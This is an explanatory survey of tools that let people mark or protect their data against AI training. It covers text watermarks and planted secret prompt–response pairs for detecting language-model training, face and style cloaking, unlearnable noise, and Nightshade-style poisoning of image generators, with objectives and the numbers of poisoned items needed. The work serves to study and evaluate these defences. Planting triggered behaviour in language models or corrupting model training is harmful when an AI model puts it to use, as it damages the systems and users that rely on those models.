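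A key has little influence where only one continuation makes sense. Nearly every candidate after "the capital of France is" is "Paris", but the key can affect which of hundreds of reasonable candidates follows "she walked into the". TRACE therefore uses a second language model to estimate how uncertain the next token is at each position, measured as the entropy H = −Σ *q* log *q*, where *q* is the probability of each possible token. It scores only the positions with the highest entropy, 40,000 out of 100,000 in the main tests.

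For each of these tokens, the tester averages its zeros and ones over the *d* rounds, giving more weight to the early rounds, where the watermark is strongest. An innocent model should average ½. She then computes

Z = (average score − ½) × √(4 *d*ₑ *n*)

where *n* is the number of scored tokens and *d*ₑ the effective number of rounds once the weights are taken into account. The square root comes from treating each 0 or 1 as a coin toss, which has a variance of ¼. With 40,000 tokens and, say, 20 effective rounds, an average of 0.502 gives a Z of about 3.6 and a p-value of about 0.0002.

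Zhang, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned three models of 3 to 7 billion parameters on each of four rewritten question-and-answer datasets. Ten of the twelve p-values were below 10⁻⁸. The lowest, 2.0 × 10⁻¹⁷², came from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model trained on medical questions. For Microsoft's Phi-3-mini, trained on the same questions, the p-value was a borderline 0.05. Rewriting also somewhat reduced the quality of that model's answers, as measured by their overlap with the reference answers, which fell from 0.30 to 0.17.

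All of these models had just been trained for three passes on a fully watermarked dataset. The signal remained strong in another test, where half of the items were watermarked. The team also trained a Llama model, already fine-tuned on one of the datasets, on a further 2.94 million unmarked items, which raised the p-value from 2.2 × 10⁻⁹⁴ to 2.6 × 10⁻³⁶. In a test on plain text, two passes of continued pretraining on a collection about machine-learning papers gave a p-value of 7.6 × 10⁻⁶. This is good evidence that TRACE can catch a company that fine-tunes a small model on somebody's dataset. We can infer little from it about the pretraining of a frontier model, where one newspaper's articles would be a tiny part of trillions of tokens and the developer would train the model a great deal more afterwards.

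Watermarking a finished text by having a language model rephrase it changes the wording, which matters more to a novelist than to the compiler of a medical quiz. In *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (2025), Fernandez, Sander and colleagues give examples from *A Christmas Carol*. Scrooge's joke that there is "more of gravy than of grave about you" became "more of gristle than of flesh about you". In another passage, his "very low fire" was given flames of "fierce intensity", yet the automatic measure of similarity scored the rewrite 0.925 out of 1.

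Program code is even harder to watermark because its wording can vary less. When a 70-billion-parameter model rewrote programs, at least 90% still worked, but none of those had a watermark detectable at a p-value of 0.001. When an 8-billion-parameter model set to choose its words more randomly rewrote them, 71% still worked, and 29% of those had a detectable watermark.

### A secret response

In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) leave the holder's own text unchanged and add new passages to it. They adapt data taggants, their earlier method for images, in which a classifier learns to give a secret label to a noise image that was not in its training data. For text, the holder generates a secret prompt and a secret response from random tokens. She publishes neither, but the passages she adds train a model to answer the prompt with the response.

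As with data taggants, a program searches for passages such that training the holder's own model on them would change its weights in nearly the same direction as training on the secret pair. The program can't adjust a word gradually, as it could a pixel, so it adjusts the probability of each token at each position and then draws the passage from those probabilities.

Because the response is random, the odds of a match can again be calculated for a model that wasn't trained on the marked text. With a vocabulary of 49,136 tokens, each token of the response has a chance of 20 in 49,136, or about 0.0004, of being among the model's 20 most likely choices. If the holder has four secrets with five-token responses, she should expect 0.008 hits out of 20, and two hits would give a p-value of about 0.00003. Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues report a p-value of 1.09 × 10⁻⁵⁵ for a model with 1.4 billion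 parameters, when the added passages made up less than 0.005% of its training tokens. The model's benchmark results didn't suffer.

Unlike the TRACE models, this model learned the mark while being pretrained from scratch, though on only 10 billion tokens. The holder also has to train her own model and know the trainer's architecture and tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. The passages worked across three sizes of the same kind of model, but the team did not test them with a different tokenizer.

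The more immediate problem is that the passages are gibberish. One includes "the authoritative East vs Adam, Lawrence will since earlier Lawrence, Grace". A standard program for screening training data rated them all low quality, so a trainer using it would discard them. A careless trainer might miss them in a large dataset, but a newspaper could hardly print them.

### When a small p-value is wrong

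A tiny p-value is convincing only if models that never trained on the watermarked text behave as the calculation assumes. Sander and colleagues saw this assumption fail when they checked their own method on such a model. They scored each combination of tokens only once, as earlier researchers had recommended, and used only the model's answers. The average p-value was below 10⁻³⁰ because the model was copying phrases from the watermarked prompts they had just sent it. When they stopped scoring sequences that had appeared in the prompt, the average rose to 0.42, close to the 0.5 that a sound test should give.

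Fernandez, Sander and colleagues found another false positive in December 2025, with a watermark called WaterMax. It has a language model write several versions of each short stretch of text as it normally would, then keeps the version with the most green tokens. They rephrased 300 passages of Dickens and tested a model that had not trained on the rephrased text. The p-value was 1.0 × 10⁻⁶, compared with 0.93 and 0.76 for two versions of the ordinary green-and-red scheme.

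The innocent model failed because WaterMax never pushes the writer towards an unnatural word. A language model would readily write any of the versions, and the holder has picked the one whose natural words are green. Another model that reads the beginning of the passage will tend to predict those same words, so too many of its predictions will be green even if it was never trained on the text.

An unlucky key can do similar damage to an ordinary watermark. Some keys happen to make common phrases green, so that unmarked English contains, say, 50.5% green tokens instead of 50%. That makes no difference in a text of 100 tokens, but over a million independent tokens it puts the count ten standard deviations above the average, with a p-value of about 10⁻²³. To avoid this, Fernandez, Sander and colleagues tried 50 keys on unmarked texts and kept the one whose p-values were spread most evenly between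 0 and 1, as they should be when there is no watermark. They then checked the error rates on 1.5 million Wikipedia articles.

TRACE's check for false alarms was much smaller. It covered twelve combinations of dataset and model without watermarked training and found no p-value below 0.10, which the paper presents as a sign of robustness. But six of the twelve were 0.98 or higher, and a sound test would be expected to produce fewer than one that high. Errors in this direction make a false accusation less likely, but they suggest that the scores don't behave quite like coin tosses, so the p-value of 2.0 × 10⁻¹⁷² can't be taken literally. The contrast with the same Llama model before training, which gave 0.46 on the medical questions, is better evidence than the size of the exponent.

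Simulations can't replace tests on real language models. In *SIGIL*, Weinberg (2026) describes detecting planted phrases with an error rate "suitable for court proceedings". All 36,000 trials behind this claim were simulated without a language model, and the scores for models not trained on the marked text were drawn from the same bell curve that the test assumes.

A holder can avoid most of these problems by applying the ranking argument to whole texts. She makes 1,000 watermarked versions of an article, each with its own key, publishes one at random and keeps the others secret. Later she tests all 1,000. Quirks of the watermark or of English affect the unpublished versions as much as the published one, so if a model wasn't trained on the published version, that version has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of scoring highest. That p-value is much higher than TRACE's, but it depends on much weaker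 assumptions, and she can lower it by combining results from several articles.

She also has to choose a p-value threshold. *Leave No Trace* counts anything below 0.05 as a detection. Suppose she tests 1,000 models, of which 100 trained on her text, and the test catches all 100. At a threshold of 0.05, she would also accuse about 45 of the other 900, so nearly a third of her accusations would be false. At a threshold of one in a million, she would expect almost no false accusations from chance. A p-value far below that, such as 10⁻³⁰, adds almost no further assurance, because a bug in the code or a leaked key is much more likely than a coincidence that rare.

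Even a sound test shows only that the model was trained on her wording. If another site reposted the article, the company may have taken it from there without ever crawling hers. Before she accuses the company of ignoring her robots.txt file, she needs other evidence, such as her server's access logs.

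## Altering images so that models learn little from them

Marking a file does not make it less useful for training, so someone who wants to deny the trainer any benefit has to change what a model learns from it. Much of the early work concerned photographs of faces. In January 2020 the *New York Times* reported that the company Clearview AI had collected more than 3 billion photos from the internet and could recognise millions of people without their consent.

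Trainers have since found ways around most of these tools, so the test results measure how well each one worked when it was new.

### Teaching a recogniser the wrong face

People had already tried to hide from face recognition by wearing specially printed glasses and patterned sweatshirts. These were conspicuous, and their designers needed full access to the model they wanted to fool, so a system's operator could defeat them by updating the model. *Fawkes* (Shan, Wenger and colleagues, 2020) instead alters the photos that people post online.

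Say Alice wants to post some holiday pictures. Fawkes looks through a public collection of faces for a person whose features are very unlike hers. (In the paper's illustration, the actress Gwyneth Paltrow gets the actor Patrick Dempsey.) For each of her photos *x*, it takes a photo *t* of that person and looks for the perturbation δ that solves

minimise distance(φ(*x* + δ), φ(*t*)), subject to |δ| < *b*

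Here φ is a feature extractor, |δ| measures how different the altered photo looks from the original, and *b* is the visibility budget. Fawkes measures |δ| with DSSIM, an index of visual dissimilarity, and sets *b* at 0.007. It adjusts the pixels 1,000 times, adding a penalty whenever the change exceeds the budget. The result still looks like Alice to her friends, but the features φ extracts from it are close to Dempsey's.

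Shan, Wenger and colleagues designed Fawkes to move the features towards those of another real face, rather than as far as possible from Alice's in any direction. They chose this because a real target makes the search faster and because extreme features would be easy for a company to spot.

A company that wants to recognise people often takes a pretrained feature extractor and trains only a final layer on top of it. This layer divides the space of possible features into regions, one for each person. If the company trains it on Alice's cloaked photos, her region will lie near Dempsey's features. When a street camera later photographs her unaltered face, its features fall far from her region, so the system identifies her as someone else whose features are closer.

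The cloak works as long as someone in the company's database resembles the real Alice more than her cloaked photos do, even if Dempsey himself isn't in it. Such a match is likely in a large database and less likely in a tiny one. The system misidentified 68% of the user's clean photos when the database held two people, and over 99% when it held more than six.

Those tests used the same feature extractor to make the cloaks and to recognise faces. Ordinary cloaks moved the features much less in a different extractor. Shan, Wenger and colleagues therefore computed the cloaks on extractors that had been through *adversarial training*, in which a network trains on correctly labelled pictures that have been altered to fool it. Such a network relies less on faint patterns that other networks don't use, so a cloak that still fools it tends to fool them too. With these cloaks, protection stayed at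 95% or more across all the extractors they tried.

They also tested three commercial services, using 50 photos of one team member as the known pictures and 32 clean ones as the test. Ordinary cloaks gave 100% protection against Microsoft's service, 34% against Amazon's and none against Face++, a Chinese service. The improved cloaks gave 100% protection against all three.

Alice also has to control nearly all the labelled photos of herself. In one test, protection fell below 39% once more than 15% of the user's photos were uncloaked, and photos posted by friends could easily make up that share. The team suggested opening a second account under another name and posting photos of someone else, altered so that their features match those of Alice's uncloaked photos. The company then has two names for the same part of the feature space. With this account, protection stayed above 87% as long as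 fewer than 31% of her photos were uncloaked, assuming she knows which extractor the company uses.

### Altering the photos in the database

In *LowKey*, Cherepanova, Foley and colleagues (2021) objected that large recognition systems don't normally train on the people they are looking for. The operator trains a network once, on millions of photos of other people, and then stores the features of every known face in a *gallery*. The system computes the features of each new photo, called a *probe*, and looks up the closest ones in the gallery. Such a system never trains on Alice's photos, so it has no last layer for her cloaks to mislead.

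LowKey therefore alters the photos that might end up in the gallery, so that a clean probe doesn't match them. This isn't strictly poisoning, since the network learns nothing from the altered photos. LowKey maximises the distance between each altered photo's features and those of the original, minus a penalty for visible changes, rather than moving the features towards another person's face. To make success against an unknown system more likely, it does this for four networks at once and counts the distance for both the altered photo and a blurred copy. It also includes the cropping and resizing that a real system would perform before computing features.

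Cherepanova and colleagues tested LowKey on a collection of over 100,000 photos of 530 people, applying it to the gallery photos of 100 of them. For Amazon's service, they added a million photos of strangers. The table gives the share of unaltered probe photos for which each service found the right person, either as the closest match or among the 50 closest.

| Gallery photos | Amazon, closest match | Amazon, top 50 | Microsoft, closest match |
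|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 93.7% | 95.4% | 90.5% |
| Fawkes, strongest setting | 77.5% | 94.9% | 74.2% |
| LowKey | 0.6% | 2.4% | 0.1% |

Fawkes made almost no difference to the top-50 figure, which matters because police often want a list of suspects rather than a single name.

These figures are hard to reconcile with the complete protection that Shan, Wenger and colleagues reported against the same two companies a year earlier. Differences in scoring probably explain some of the gap. Amazon's service reports a match when the similarity passes a threshold, so a cloak can succeed in a small test by making the user's photos look slightly less like her. In the larger test, a Fawkes user stayed hidden only if some stranger's photo resembled her more than her own cloaked photos did. The later test is the better guide because searching a large database is closer to what Clearview does.

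LowKey's own figures also come from favourable conditions. In a smaller test with full-size photos of ten people, Amazon's service still put the right person in the top 50 for 32.5% of probes, even with the filter at its strongest. The figure fell to 11% when each person had only five photos in the gallery instead of about 17, so posting fewer pictures helps regardless of the filter. The filter is visible, mostly as changed skin texture and spots. When the researchers made the changes fainter, Amazon's top-50 rate in the main test rose from 2.4% to 17.2%. They suspected that nobody can fool the best recognition systems without leaving visible traces.

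Protection may also depend on who is in the picture. Rosenberg, Tang and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness Properties of Face Recognition and Obfuscation Systems*, tested LowKey and a similar tool, Face-Off, on photos labelled by race and sex. They found that recognition networks are better at telling apart people from different groups than people within one group, so each group's faces form a cluster in feature space. An altered face tends to stay inside its original cluster, and making it pass for someone in another group takes a larger and more visible change.

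Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that the tools work less well for people in minority groups, especially against commercial services, but they are less clear about why. They write that minority faces need stronger changes to hide them, but also that a weaker change is enough to make such a face pass for a particular other person. The unequal results are therefore better established than any rule about how much alteration different people need. Training the recognition network on balanced data narrowed the differences but did not remove them, and the person posting the photo can't control how the operator trains its network. The researchers didn't test Fawkes, but it deliberately picks a very dissimilar face as its target, so it may often attempt the more difficult move between clusters.

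### Disguising an artist's style

In early 2023, fine-tuning a freely available image generator to copy an illustrator's style took about 20 of her pictures and less than 20 minutes on a cheap graphics card. Shawn Shan and other members of the Fawkes group at the University of Chicago began working on the problem after artists approached them. In *Glaze*, Shan, Cryan and colleagues (2023) first tried existing face cloaks and found that they didn't prevent the copying even when the alterations were obvious.

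A face recogniser's features mainly describe whose face it is. An image generator has to rebuild a picture from its features, so they also describe the objects in it, their positions and their colours. A cloak can change an image only so much before the changes become too visible, and one that shifts all of these features at once uses most of that allowance on things that don't matter to an illustrator. She can accept a model that learns to paint forests, provided that it doesn't paint them in her style.

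Nobody has a mathematical definition of style. Glaze avoids the need for one by using a style-transfer model, a program that repaints a picture in another style while keeping its content. If the illustrator's forest and a Van Gogh version of it show the same trees in the same places, most of the difference between their features must come from style.

Glaze first chooses a target style. It compares the average features of the artist's pictures with those of candidate styles (1,119 in the tests) and ranks the candidates by distance. It then picks one at random from between the 50th and 75th percentiles. A style too close to the artist's own would be useless, because few people would notice if a model's imitation of an impressionist looked Fauvist. The artist does best to keep the same target for all their work, so that every cloaked picture shifts a model towards the same wrong style.

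Next, the style-transfer model Ω repaints each picture *x* in the target style T. Glaze then looks for the perturbation that solves

minimise distance(φ(*x* + δ), φ(Ω(*x*, T))), subject to |δ| < *b*

Glaze uses the same objective as Fawkes, but with the repainted picture in place of another person's photo. It measures visibility with LPIPS, which compares two pictures through the features of a neural network, and the team set the budget *b* at 0.05. Each published picture looks almost unchanged, but a model fine-tuned on enough of these pictures associates the artist's name with a style closer to Van Gogh's.

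To test whether this worked, Shan, Cryan and colleagues imitated artists by fine-tuning two image generators, including Stable Diffusion 2.1, on unpublished pictures supplied by four living artists and on work by 195 historical ones. More than 1,100 artists judged the results in a first survey, and 151 of them took part in a second with harder tests. Each participant saw four imitations next to four originals and rated on a five-point scale how well the protection had worked.

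| Visibility budget | Judged "successful" or "very successful" | Imitations that a program assigned to a different genre |
|---|---|---|
| No cloak | 4.6% | 2.4% |
| 0.05 | 93.3% | 96.0% |
| 0.1 | 95.9% | 98.2% |
| 0.2 | 96.1% | 98.5% |

Over 92% of the artists said they would post cloaked pictures on their own sites at a budget of 0.05. Nearly a third would accept a budget of 0.2, at which the changes are easy to see. Many already added visible watermarks to their work or reduced its resolution.

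The low score for uncloaked work suggests that the judges weren't simply approving anything that promised to protect them. But they also counted the protection as successful when an imitation was just badly made, so 93.3% is how often they rated the copying a failure, for whatever reason. They also had trained eyes, and several artists in the same survey said they could spot differences between originals and *unprotected* imitations but doubted that the public would. A client looking for a cheap book cover might accept a picture that a professional illustrator would call a failed copy.

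Glaze worked much better than Fawkes when some of the pictures were unprotected. When an artist had cloaked only a quarter of the pictures that the copyist used, raters still judged the protection successful in 87.2% of ratings. Shan, Cryan and colleagues attribute this to the different kinds of output. A recogniser outputs a name, and it may still give the right one if the cloak is slightly weaker. A generator can mix two styles in any proportion, so even a small shift towards Van Gogh's style leaves some of his brushstrokes in the imitation.

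The team released Glaze as a free program in March 2023, and by June artists had downloaded it more than 740,000 times. According to the project's home page, *Protecting Artists from Generative AI*, the current version is 2.2, for Windows. Artists who use a Mac, a phone or an older computer can apply for an invitation to WebGlaze, which runs on servers that the researchers pay for with grants. The team keeps Glaze's code private to make attacks harder, and changed version 2.1 in response to an attack published in June 2024.

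Glaze's developers also list weaknesses unrelated to attackers. The changes are more visible on flat colours and smooth backgrounds, which are common in cartoons. Glaze also does little for styles that the generator had already learned before fine-tuning, such as impressionism or the look of a popular anime game.

The same approach could help people whose faces end up in deepfakes. Offenders often fine-tune a generator on only a handful of pictures of the victim, so she may be able to protect a large share of those pictures. Monash University and the Australian Federal Police are building a tool for this called Silverer. It had been in development for a year when Cyber Daily covered it in *AFP, Monash University join forces to fight AI-generative crime* (November 2025). Elizabeth Perry, the doctoral student who leads the project, says in the Australian Federal Police's *AFP and Monash University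 poison data to combat AI-generative crime* that Silverer adds a subtle pattern to each picture, which the generator learns to reproduce instead of the person.

Silverer was still a prototype at that point, and the announcement included no test results. Police Commander Rob Nelson compared such tools to speed bumps on an illegal drag racing strip, and noted that people tend to find ways around them soon after they appear.

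### Noise that leaves nothing to learn

Fawkes and Glaze give a model something false to learn. Huang, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Unlearnable Examples*, tried to leave it with nothing to learn at all, using noise that makes each picture *easier* for a network to classify. They compute the noise by solving

min over θ of the average, over all pictures (*x*, *y*), of [ min over δ of L(*f*(*x* + δ), *y*) ], subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

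Here *f* is a surrogate network with weights θ, *y* is the correct label, L is the loss, and ε is the most the noise may change any pixel, which in their tests was 8 brightness levels out of 255. Ordinary training uses only the outer minimisation. The inner one adjusts the images to lower the same loss, whereas an ordinary adversarial attack adjusts them to raise it. A program alternates between the two minimisations, training the surrogate for a few steps and then changing every pixel slightly to lower the loss, until the surrogate makes almost no errors.

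Adding noise that makes a picture easier for a network to classify can keep the network from learning much from it, because training changes weights only in response to errors. Suppose a network gives the label "bird" a probability of 0.2 for a picture of a bird. With the usual loss function, the push on its score for "bird" is proportional to 1 − 0.2, or 0.8. If noise raises the probability to 0.999, the push is 800 times weaker, at 0.001, and the network learns hardly anything about beaks or feathers from the picture.

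That can't be the whole explanation, because the trainer's network isn't the surrogate. It starts with random weights, so it can't yet use the noise, and its loss is high. The noise is the easiest thing to learn to bring the loss down, because it predicts the label more reliably than features of the bird such as its beak. Once the network can classify the training pictures by their noise, it stops making errors on them, so training no longer pushes it to learn what birds look like. Researchers call this a *shortcut*. It fails on clean pictures because they don't contain the noise.

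The shortcut is easy to see when the data holder adds the same pattern to every picture in a class, which Huang and colleagues call class-wise noise. Even random patterns then did serious damage, although a trainer could avoid most of it by stopping early, after about 15 passes through the data. The computed noise worked throughout training. When every picture had its own noise, only the computed noise worked. Huang and colleagues see no explicit link between noise and label in that case, and they attribute the effect to the low errors alone. There may still be a hidden link, because the program designed the noise on every bird picture to make the same surrogate model classify it as a bird.

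In a test on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes, a ResNet-18 network trained on the clean pictures classified 94.77% of the test pictures correctly. The same kind of network trained on altered pictures, each with its own noise, classified 19.93% correctly, where guessing would give 10%.

### When only some of the pictures carry the noise

That result is for a training set in which every picture has been altered. A data holder usually controls only some of the pictures, and the result is then very different. The table gives the accuracy on clean test pictures when only part of the training set was altered. With nothing altered, accuracy was 94.95%.

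| Share of the pictures altered | Trained on everything | Trained on the clean pictures only |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 94.38% | 93.75% |
| 40% | 93.10% | 92.56% |
| 60% | 91.90% | 89.77% |
| 80% | 86.85% | 84.30% |
| 100% | 19.93% | – |

The model was still fairly accurate when four fifths of its training images were altered. Nearly all of that accuracy came from the clean fifth, which would have given 84.30% alone. Unlearnable examples therefore don't damage a model that has enough other data to learn from. They come close to what a data holder wants if her aim is to keep models from learning from her images.

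Altering the pictures was not quite as effective as leaving them out, though, because the network evidently learned a little from them. Leaving out 80% of the pictures lowered its accuracy by 10.65 percentage points, and adding them back in altered form recovered 2.55 of these, or about a quarter. In the test with 20% altered, adding them back recovered about half of a much smaller loss, although differences that small may be partly chance.

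A data holder can achieve more if she controls a whole class. When Huang and colleagues altered all the bird pictures in CIFAR-10 and no others, the model failed to recognise most clean birds but still recognised the other nine classes. In a recognition system that treats each person as a class, Alice's photos make up a whole class, as the bird pictures did. Huang and colleagues tested this case by altering the photos of 50 of the more than 10,000 people in a collection, using noise computed from photos of 100 other people in a different collection. The trained system recognised 16% of the clean photos of those 50 people, compared with 86% for everyone else.

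When they used the same network to judge whether two photos showed the same person, it still did well on the 50. It had learned to describe faces from the other 10,525 people and could apply this to faces it had learned nothing about. This ability collapsed only when they altered the entire collection, and the score fell from 0.9975 to 0.5321, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. *LowKey* made the same objection, that a system that matches faces by their features doesn't need to learn any particular person's face in advance.

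### Guarantees and keys

Huang and colleagues found that adversarial training weakened their noise considerably, allowing a model to reach about 79% accuracy on CIFAR-10. To counter this, *Robust Unlearnable Examples* (2022) adds a third layer of optimisation. Its noise minimises the loss that remains after an adversarial trainer has perturbed each picture to maximise that loss, so the objective becomes min-min-max.

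A new defence works only until someone finds a better way to train. *Provably Unlearnable Data Examples* (2024) tries to offer a guarantee. Its method calculates an upper limit on how accurate a classifier trained on a given set of altered images could be on clean data, and this limit holds with at least a stated probability. The paper also describes noise that achieves lower limits than earlier kinds.

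The guarantee covers only classifiers whose weights lie within a particular region. A trainer who uses an unusual method, such as adversarial training, may produce a classifier outside that region, where the guarantee doesn't apply, so it is less reassuring to an illustrator than the word "provably" suggests. The calculated ceiling also differs from the accuracy that models actually reach, and making the noise takes a lot of computation.

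Some data holders would willingly let a trainer use their pictures for a fee. In principle, they could publish altered pictures, *x* + δ, and give licensed trainers the noise, δ. Subtracting it recovers the originals, as long as nobody has compressed or resized the files. If every picture has its own noise, the noise files are as large as the collection, and the holder might as well send the originals. With class-wise noise, ten small patterns would be enough to restore all of CIFAR-10. But a single leaked pattern would let anyone restore a whole class, and Huang and colleagues warn that class-wise noise is also easier to expose.

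### Unlearnable text

This kind of noise relies on pixels that can change slightly and on a fixed list of labels. Text has no pixels, and people mostly fine-tune language models to follow instructions or to reason, where the right answer may be several paragraphs long. Earlier attempts at unlearnable text planted particular words that went with each label, which worked for tasks such as sorting reviews into positive and negative.

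*TextCloak* (Zhao, Ma and colleagues, 2026) targets the fine-tuning of large language models. It is meant for someone who publishes questions with answers, such as advice forum posts or course materials, and is happy for people to read them but not for a company to train on them. The method rewrites the questions in fluent English and leaves the answers unchanged.

They also gave up the idea of lowering the training loss. A large language model already knows so much from its earlier training that a low loss on the altered text doesn't guarantee a worse model. TextCloak measures the harm directly. A language model rewrites a small batch of questions in several different ways. For each version, the program fine-tunes a surrogate model on the result and tests it on clean examples that it set aside beforehand. The score is

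S = error after training on the rewritten batch − error after training on the original batch

A version scores lower if its meaning strays too far from the original or if another language model rates its wording as too unnatural. The program then adjusts the rewriting model to make versions like the higher-scoring ones more likely, and repeats the process with new batches. This is reinforcement learning, a kind of trial and error. It suits text because the program only has to compare how much harm whole rewrites did, without calculating how a tiny change to a word would affect the result.

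The data holder doesn't need to know which language model the trainer will use, or how. Zhao and colleagues tested TextCloak on six datasets and nine language models, including kinds that TextCloak had not used as surrogates, and report that it consistently impaired fine-tuning. It also worked against trainers who knew about the protection and tried to counter it, for example by rewording the text or mixing in clean data from elsewhere.

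However, the score S is an imperfect measure of denial. A positive S means that the model learned less from the rewritten text than it would have from the original. The model may still have improved by training on the rewritten text, in which case the trainer has gained from it.

The check on meaning is also more lenient than it looks, because the program attaches the same answer to the original and rewritten questions before comparing them. If the answer is 500 words long and the question 20, the two texts will look very similar even if the question's meaning has changed slightly. That change might matter more to a reader of a medical forum than to the trainer. Since the published answers are unaltered, a trainer who suspects the questions have been rewritten could discard them and have another language model write new ones.

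## Poisoning data to damage the model that takes it

Unlearnable examples do little harm to a trainer who has plenty of other data. A data holder who wants the trainer to lose something by taking her work needs poison that damages the model.

Poisoning large image generators long looked infeasible. *Nightshade* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2023) reports that earlier attacks typically had to poison close to 20% of the training set, which for LAION-5B would be about a billion images. The researchers, from the University of Chicago group that had already made Fawkes and Glaze, reduced this to a few hundred by attacking one word at a time.

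### Few pictures for any one word

An image generator learns what "dragon" means mainly from pictures with dragons in their captions, which make up a small share of its training data. Shan, Ding and colleagues counted the words in the captions of LAION-Aesthetic, a selection of about 600 million pictures from the LAION collection. More than 92% of the concepts each appeared with fewer than 0.04% of the pictures, or 240,000. They call this *concept sparsity*. Someone who wants to corrupt "dragon" therefore only has to outweigh the other pictures of dragons, not the hundreds of millions of pictures of everything else.

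The crudest way to poison a model's training data is to publish images with wrong captions, such as photographs of cats captioned "dog". Shawn Shan's dissertation, *Protecting and Empowering Stakeholders in Today's AI Ecosystem* (Shan, 2025), describes a test in which his team added such mislabelled pairs to the training data of SDXL, a large version of Stable Diffusion. A thousand pairs visibly changed the pictures that SDXL produced for "dog", but 500 did not.

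Mislabelled pictures are also easy to catch. A program that scores how well captions fit their pictures found 89% of them, but wrongly flagged 10% of ordinary pictures. Mislabelling is impractical for an artist who wants to show people her paintings of dogs, because she can't post pictures of cats instead.

### How a picture of a dog gets the features of a cat

Nightshade keeps the dog and its truthful caption. It first has an ordinary image generator produce "a photo of a cat", which serves as the anchor picture *a*. For a real picture of a dog, *x*, it then looks for the perturbation δ that solves

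minimise distance(φ(*x* + δ), φ(*a*)), subject to |δ| < *b*

This objective is the same as Glaze's, except that the target is a picture of a cat instead of the repainted picture. The team set the visibility budget *b* at 0.07 on the same LPIPS scale. People still see a dog, and "dog" is still the right caption. But the extractor φ computes features close to a cat's, so a generator trained on the image and caption learns to connect the word "dog" with the features of cats.

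The team used generated images of cats as anchors because they are much more alike than photographs of real cats. Photographs show different breeds, poses and settings, so each would shift the model's weights in a slightly different direction, and many of the changes would cancel out. When all the dog images are altered to resemble similar cats, their effects add up, and fewer of them are needed.

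Shan also examined which parts of a picture a generator associates with each word of the prompt. In a model he had poisoned to produce bananas for "hat", the word was associated with the banana. The poison had evidently changed the word's meaning in the model, not just made the picture blurrier or stranger.

Glaze is designed to disrupt fine-tuning and isn't effective at damaging general-purpose models. When its developers tested similar cloaks on such models, the cloaks worked barely better than wrong captions.

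### How many pictures it took

The researchers tested Nightshade on four generators. They trained one from scratch on a million captioned pictures. The other three were finished models that they trained further on 100,000 pictures, as a company might when it updates a product. The table shows how often each generator produced the wrong thing after training on 200 poisoned pictures for one concept. A separate program, CLIP, judged the results. The last column covers cases where the poisoner computed the perturbations on one of the other generators.

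| Generator | Clean pictures in the training run | Poison computed on the same model | Poison computed on another model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent diffusion, from scratch | 1,000,000 | 96% | 87–90% |
| Stable Diffusion 2, updated | 100,000 | 87% | 76–85% |
| SDXL, updated | 100,000 | 91% | 72–80% |
| DeepFloyd, updated | 100,000 | 90% | 79–90% |

The last column matters most to artists, who have to rely on a surrogate model. The poison also worked on longer prompts. SDXL failed in about 90% of cases whether the user asked for a photo of a dog, a blue dog, a dog seen from behind or a dog in the Amazon rainforest.

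Ben Zhao, who leads the group with Heather Zheng, said on a University of Chicago podcast that 200 pictures of cows with the features of cars could be enough for a model to learn that a cow has four wheels and a bumper, even though such models train on hundreds of millions of pictures. His example fairly describes the experiments with updated models but leaves out how small the updates were. If a word occurs in 0.04% of captions, a random batch of 100,000 pictures contains about 40 examples of it. The 200 poisoned pictures would outnumber the clean examples of that word five to one.

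A model trained from scratch on billions of pictures would be much harder to poison. When Shan, Ding and colleagues gave their from-scratch model more clean pictures of a concept, the number of poisoned pictures needed rose in proportion, averaging about 2% of the clean pictures related to that concept. If that ratio holds at larger scales, and 0.04% of five billion pictures (two million) show dragons, poisoning the concept would take 40,000 altered pictures. An illustrator with 200 paintings could not supply that many, but a large group of illustrators might, if they agreed on what the model should produce instead of dragons.

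### How the damage spreads

A model represents every word as a list of numbers, and words with related meanings tend to have similar lists. A generator that has learned to draw cats for "dog" will therefore also produce wrong images for related words. The team poisoned one concept at a time in SDXL and checked about 2,000 others, grouped by their distance from the poisoned one. "Puppy" is very close to "dog", "husky" is a little further away, and "wolf" is further still.

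| Distance from the poisoned concept | Average number of concepts | Wrong output with 100 poisoned pictures | With 200 | With 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the concept itself) | 1 | 85% | 96% | 97% |
| Up to 3 | 5 | 76% | 94% | 96% |
| 3 to 6 | 13 | 69% | 79% | 88% |
| 6 to 9 | 52 | 22% | 36% | 55% |
| Over 9 | 1,929 | 5% | 5% | 6% |

The figures in the bottom row barely change as the poison increases, so they probably reflect mistakes by the program that judged the pictures. The damage in the rows above is considerable, and 300 poisoned pictures seriously affected about 70 concepts that nobody had attacked.

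Some of the damage spreads by association more than by similarity. After the team poisoned "fantasy art", the model also got dragons wrong, along with castles from *The Lord of the Rings* and paintings in the style of Michael Whelan, a well-known fantasy illustrator. It still produced ordinary chairs, ordinary castles and imitations of Van Gogh.

Several people can poison the same model without their attacks interfering with each other. The team used 100 pictures per concept to make a model produce cats for "dog" and impressionism for "fantasy art". When asked for a dog in a fantasy art style, the model produced a cat that looked vaguely impressionist.

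Shan reports that the whole SDXL model failed after the team separately poisoned hundreds of randomly chosen nouns with 100 pictures each. On FID, a standard measure of image quality where lower is better, the clean model scored 15.0. With 250 poisoned nouns it scored 39.6, worse than a generator from 2017 (35.5), and with 500 it scored 47.4, close to a program that outputs random noise (49.4). By then the model could no longer draw a seashell or a person, though the team had attacked neither word.

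Ruining a whole generator is much harder than corrupting one word, however. Poisoning 250 nouns this way took 25,000 pictures, and the update contained only 100,000 clean ones. About a fifth of the data was poisoned, the same share that the older attacks needed. The model trained from scratch on a million pictures kept working until the team had poisoned about 500 concepts.

### No known effect on a commercial model

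The group released Nightshade as a free program in early 2024. People downloaded it 250,000 times in the first five days, according to Shan, and more than two million times by March 2025, according to Chicago magazine's *The Great AI Art Heist* (2025). Kim Van Deun, a Belgian fantasy illustrator whose email first drew the group into the subject, told the magazine that she prefers Nightshade to Glaze and expects it to have more impact.

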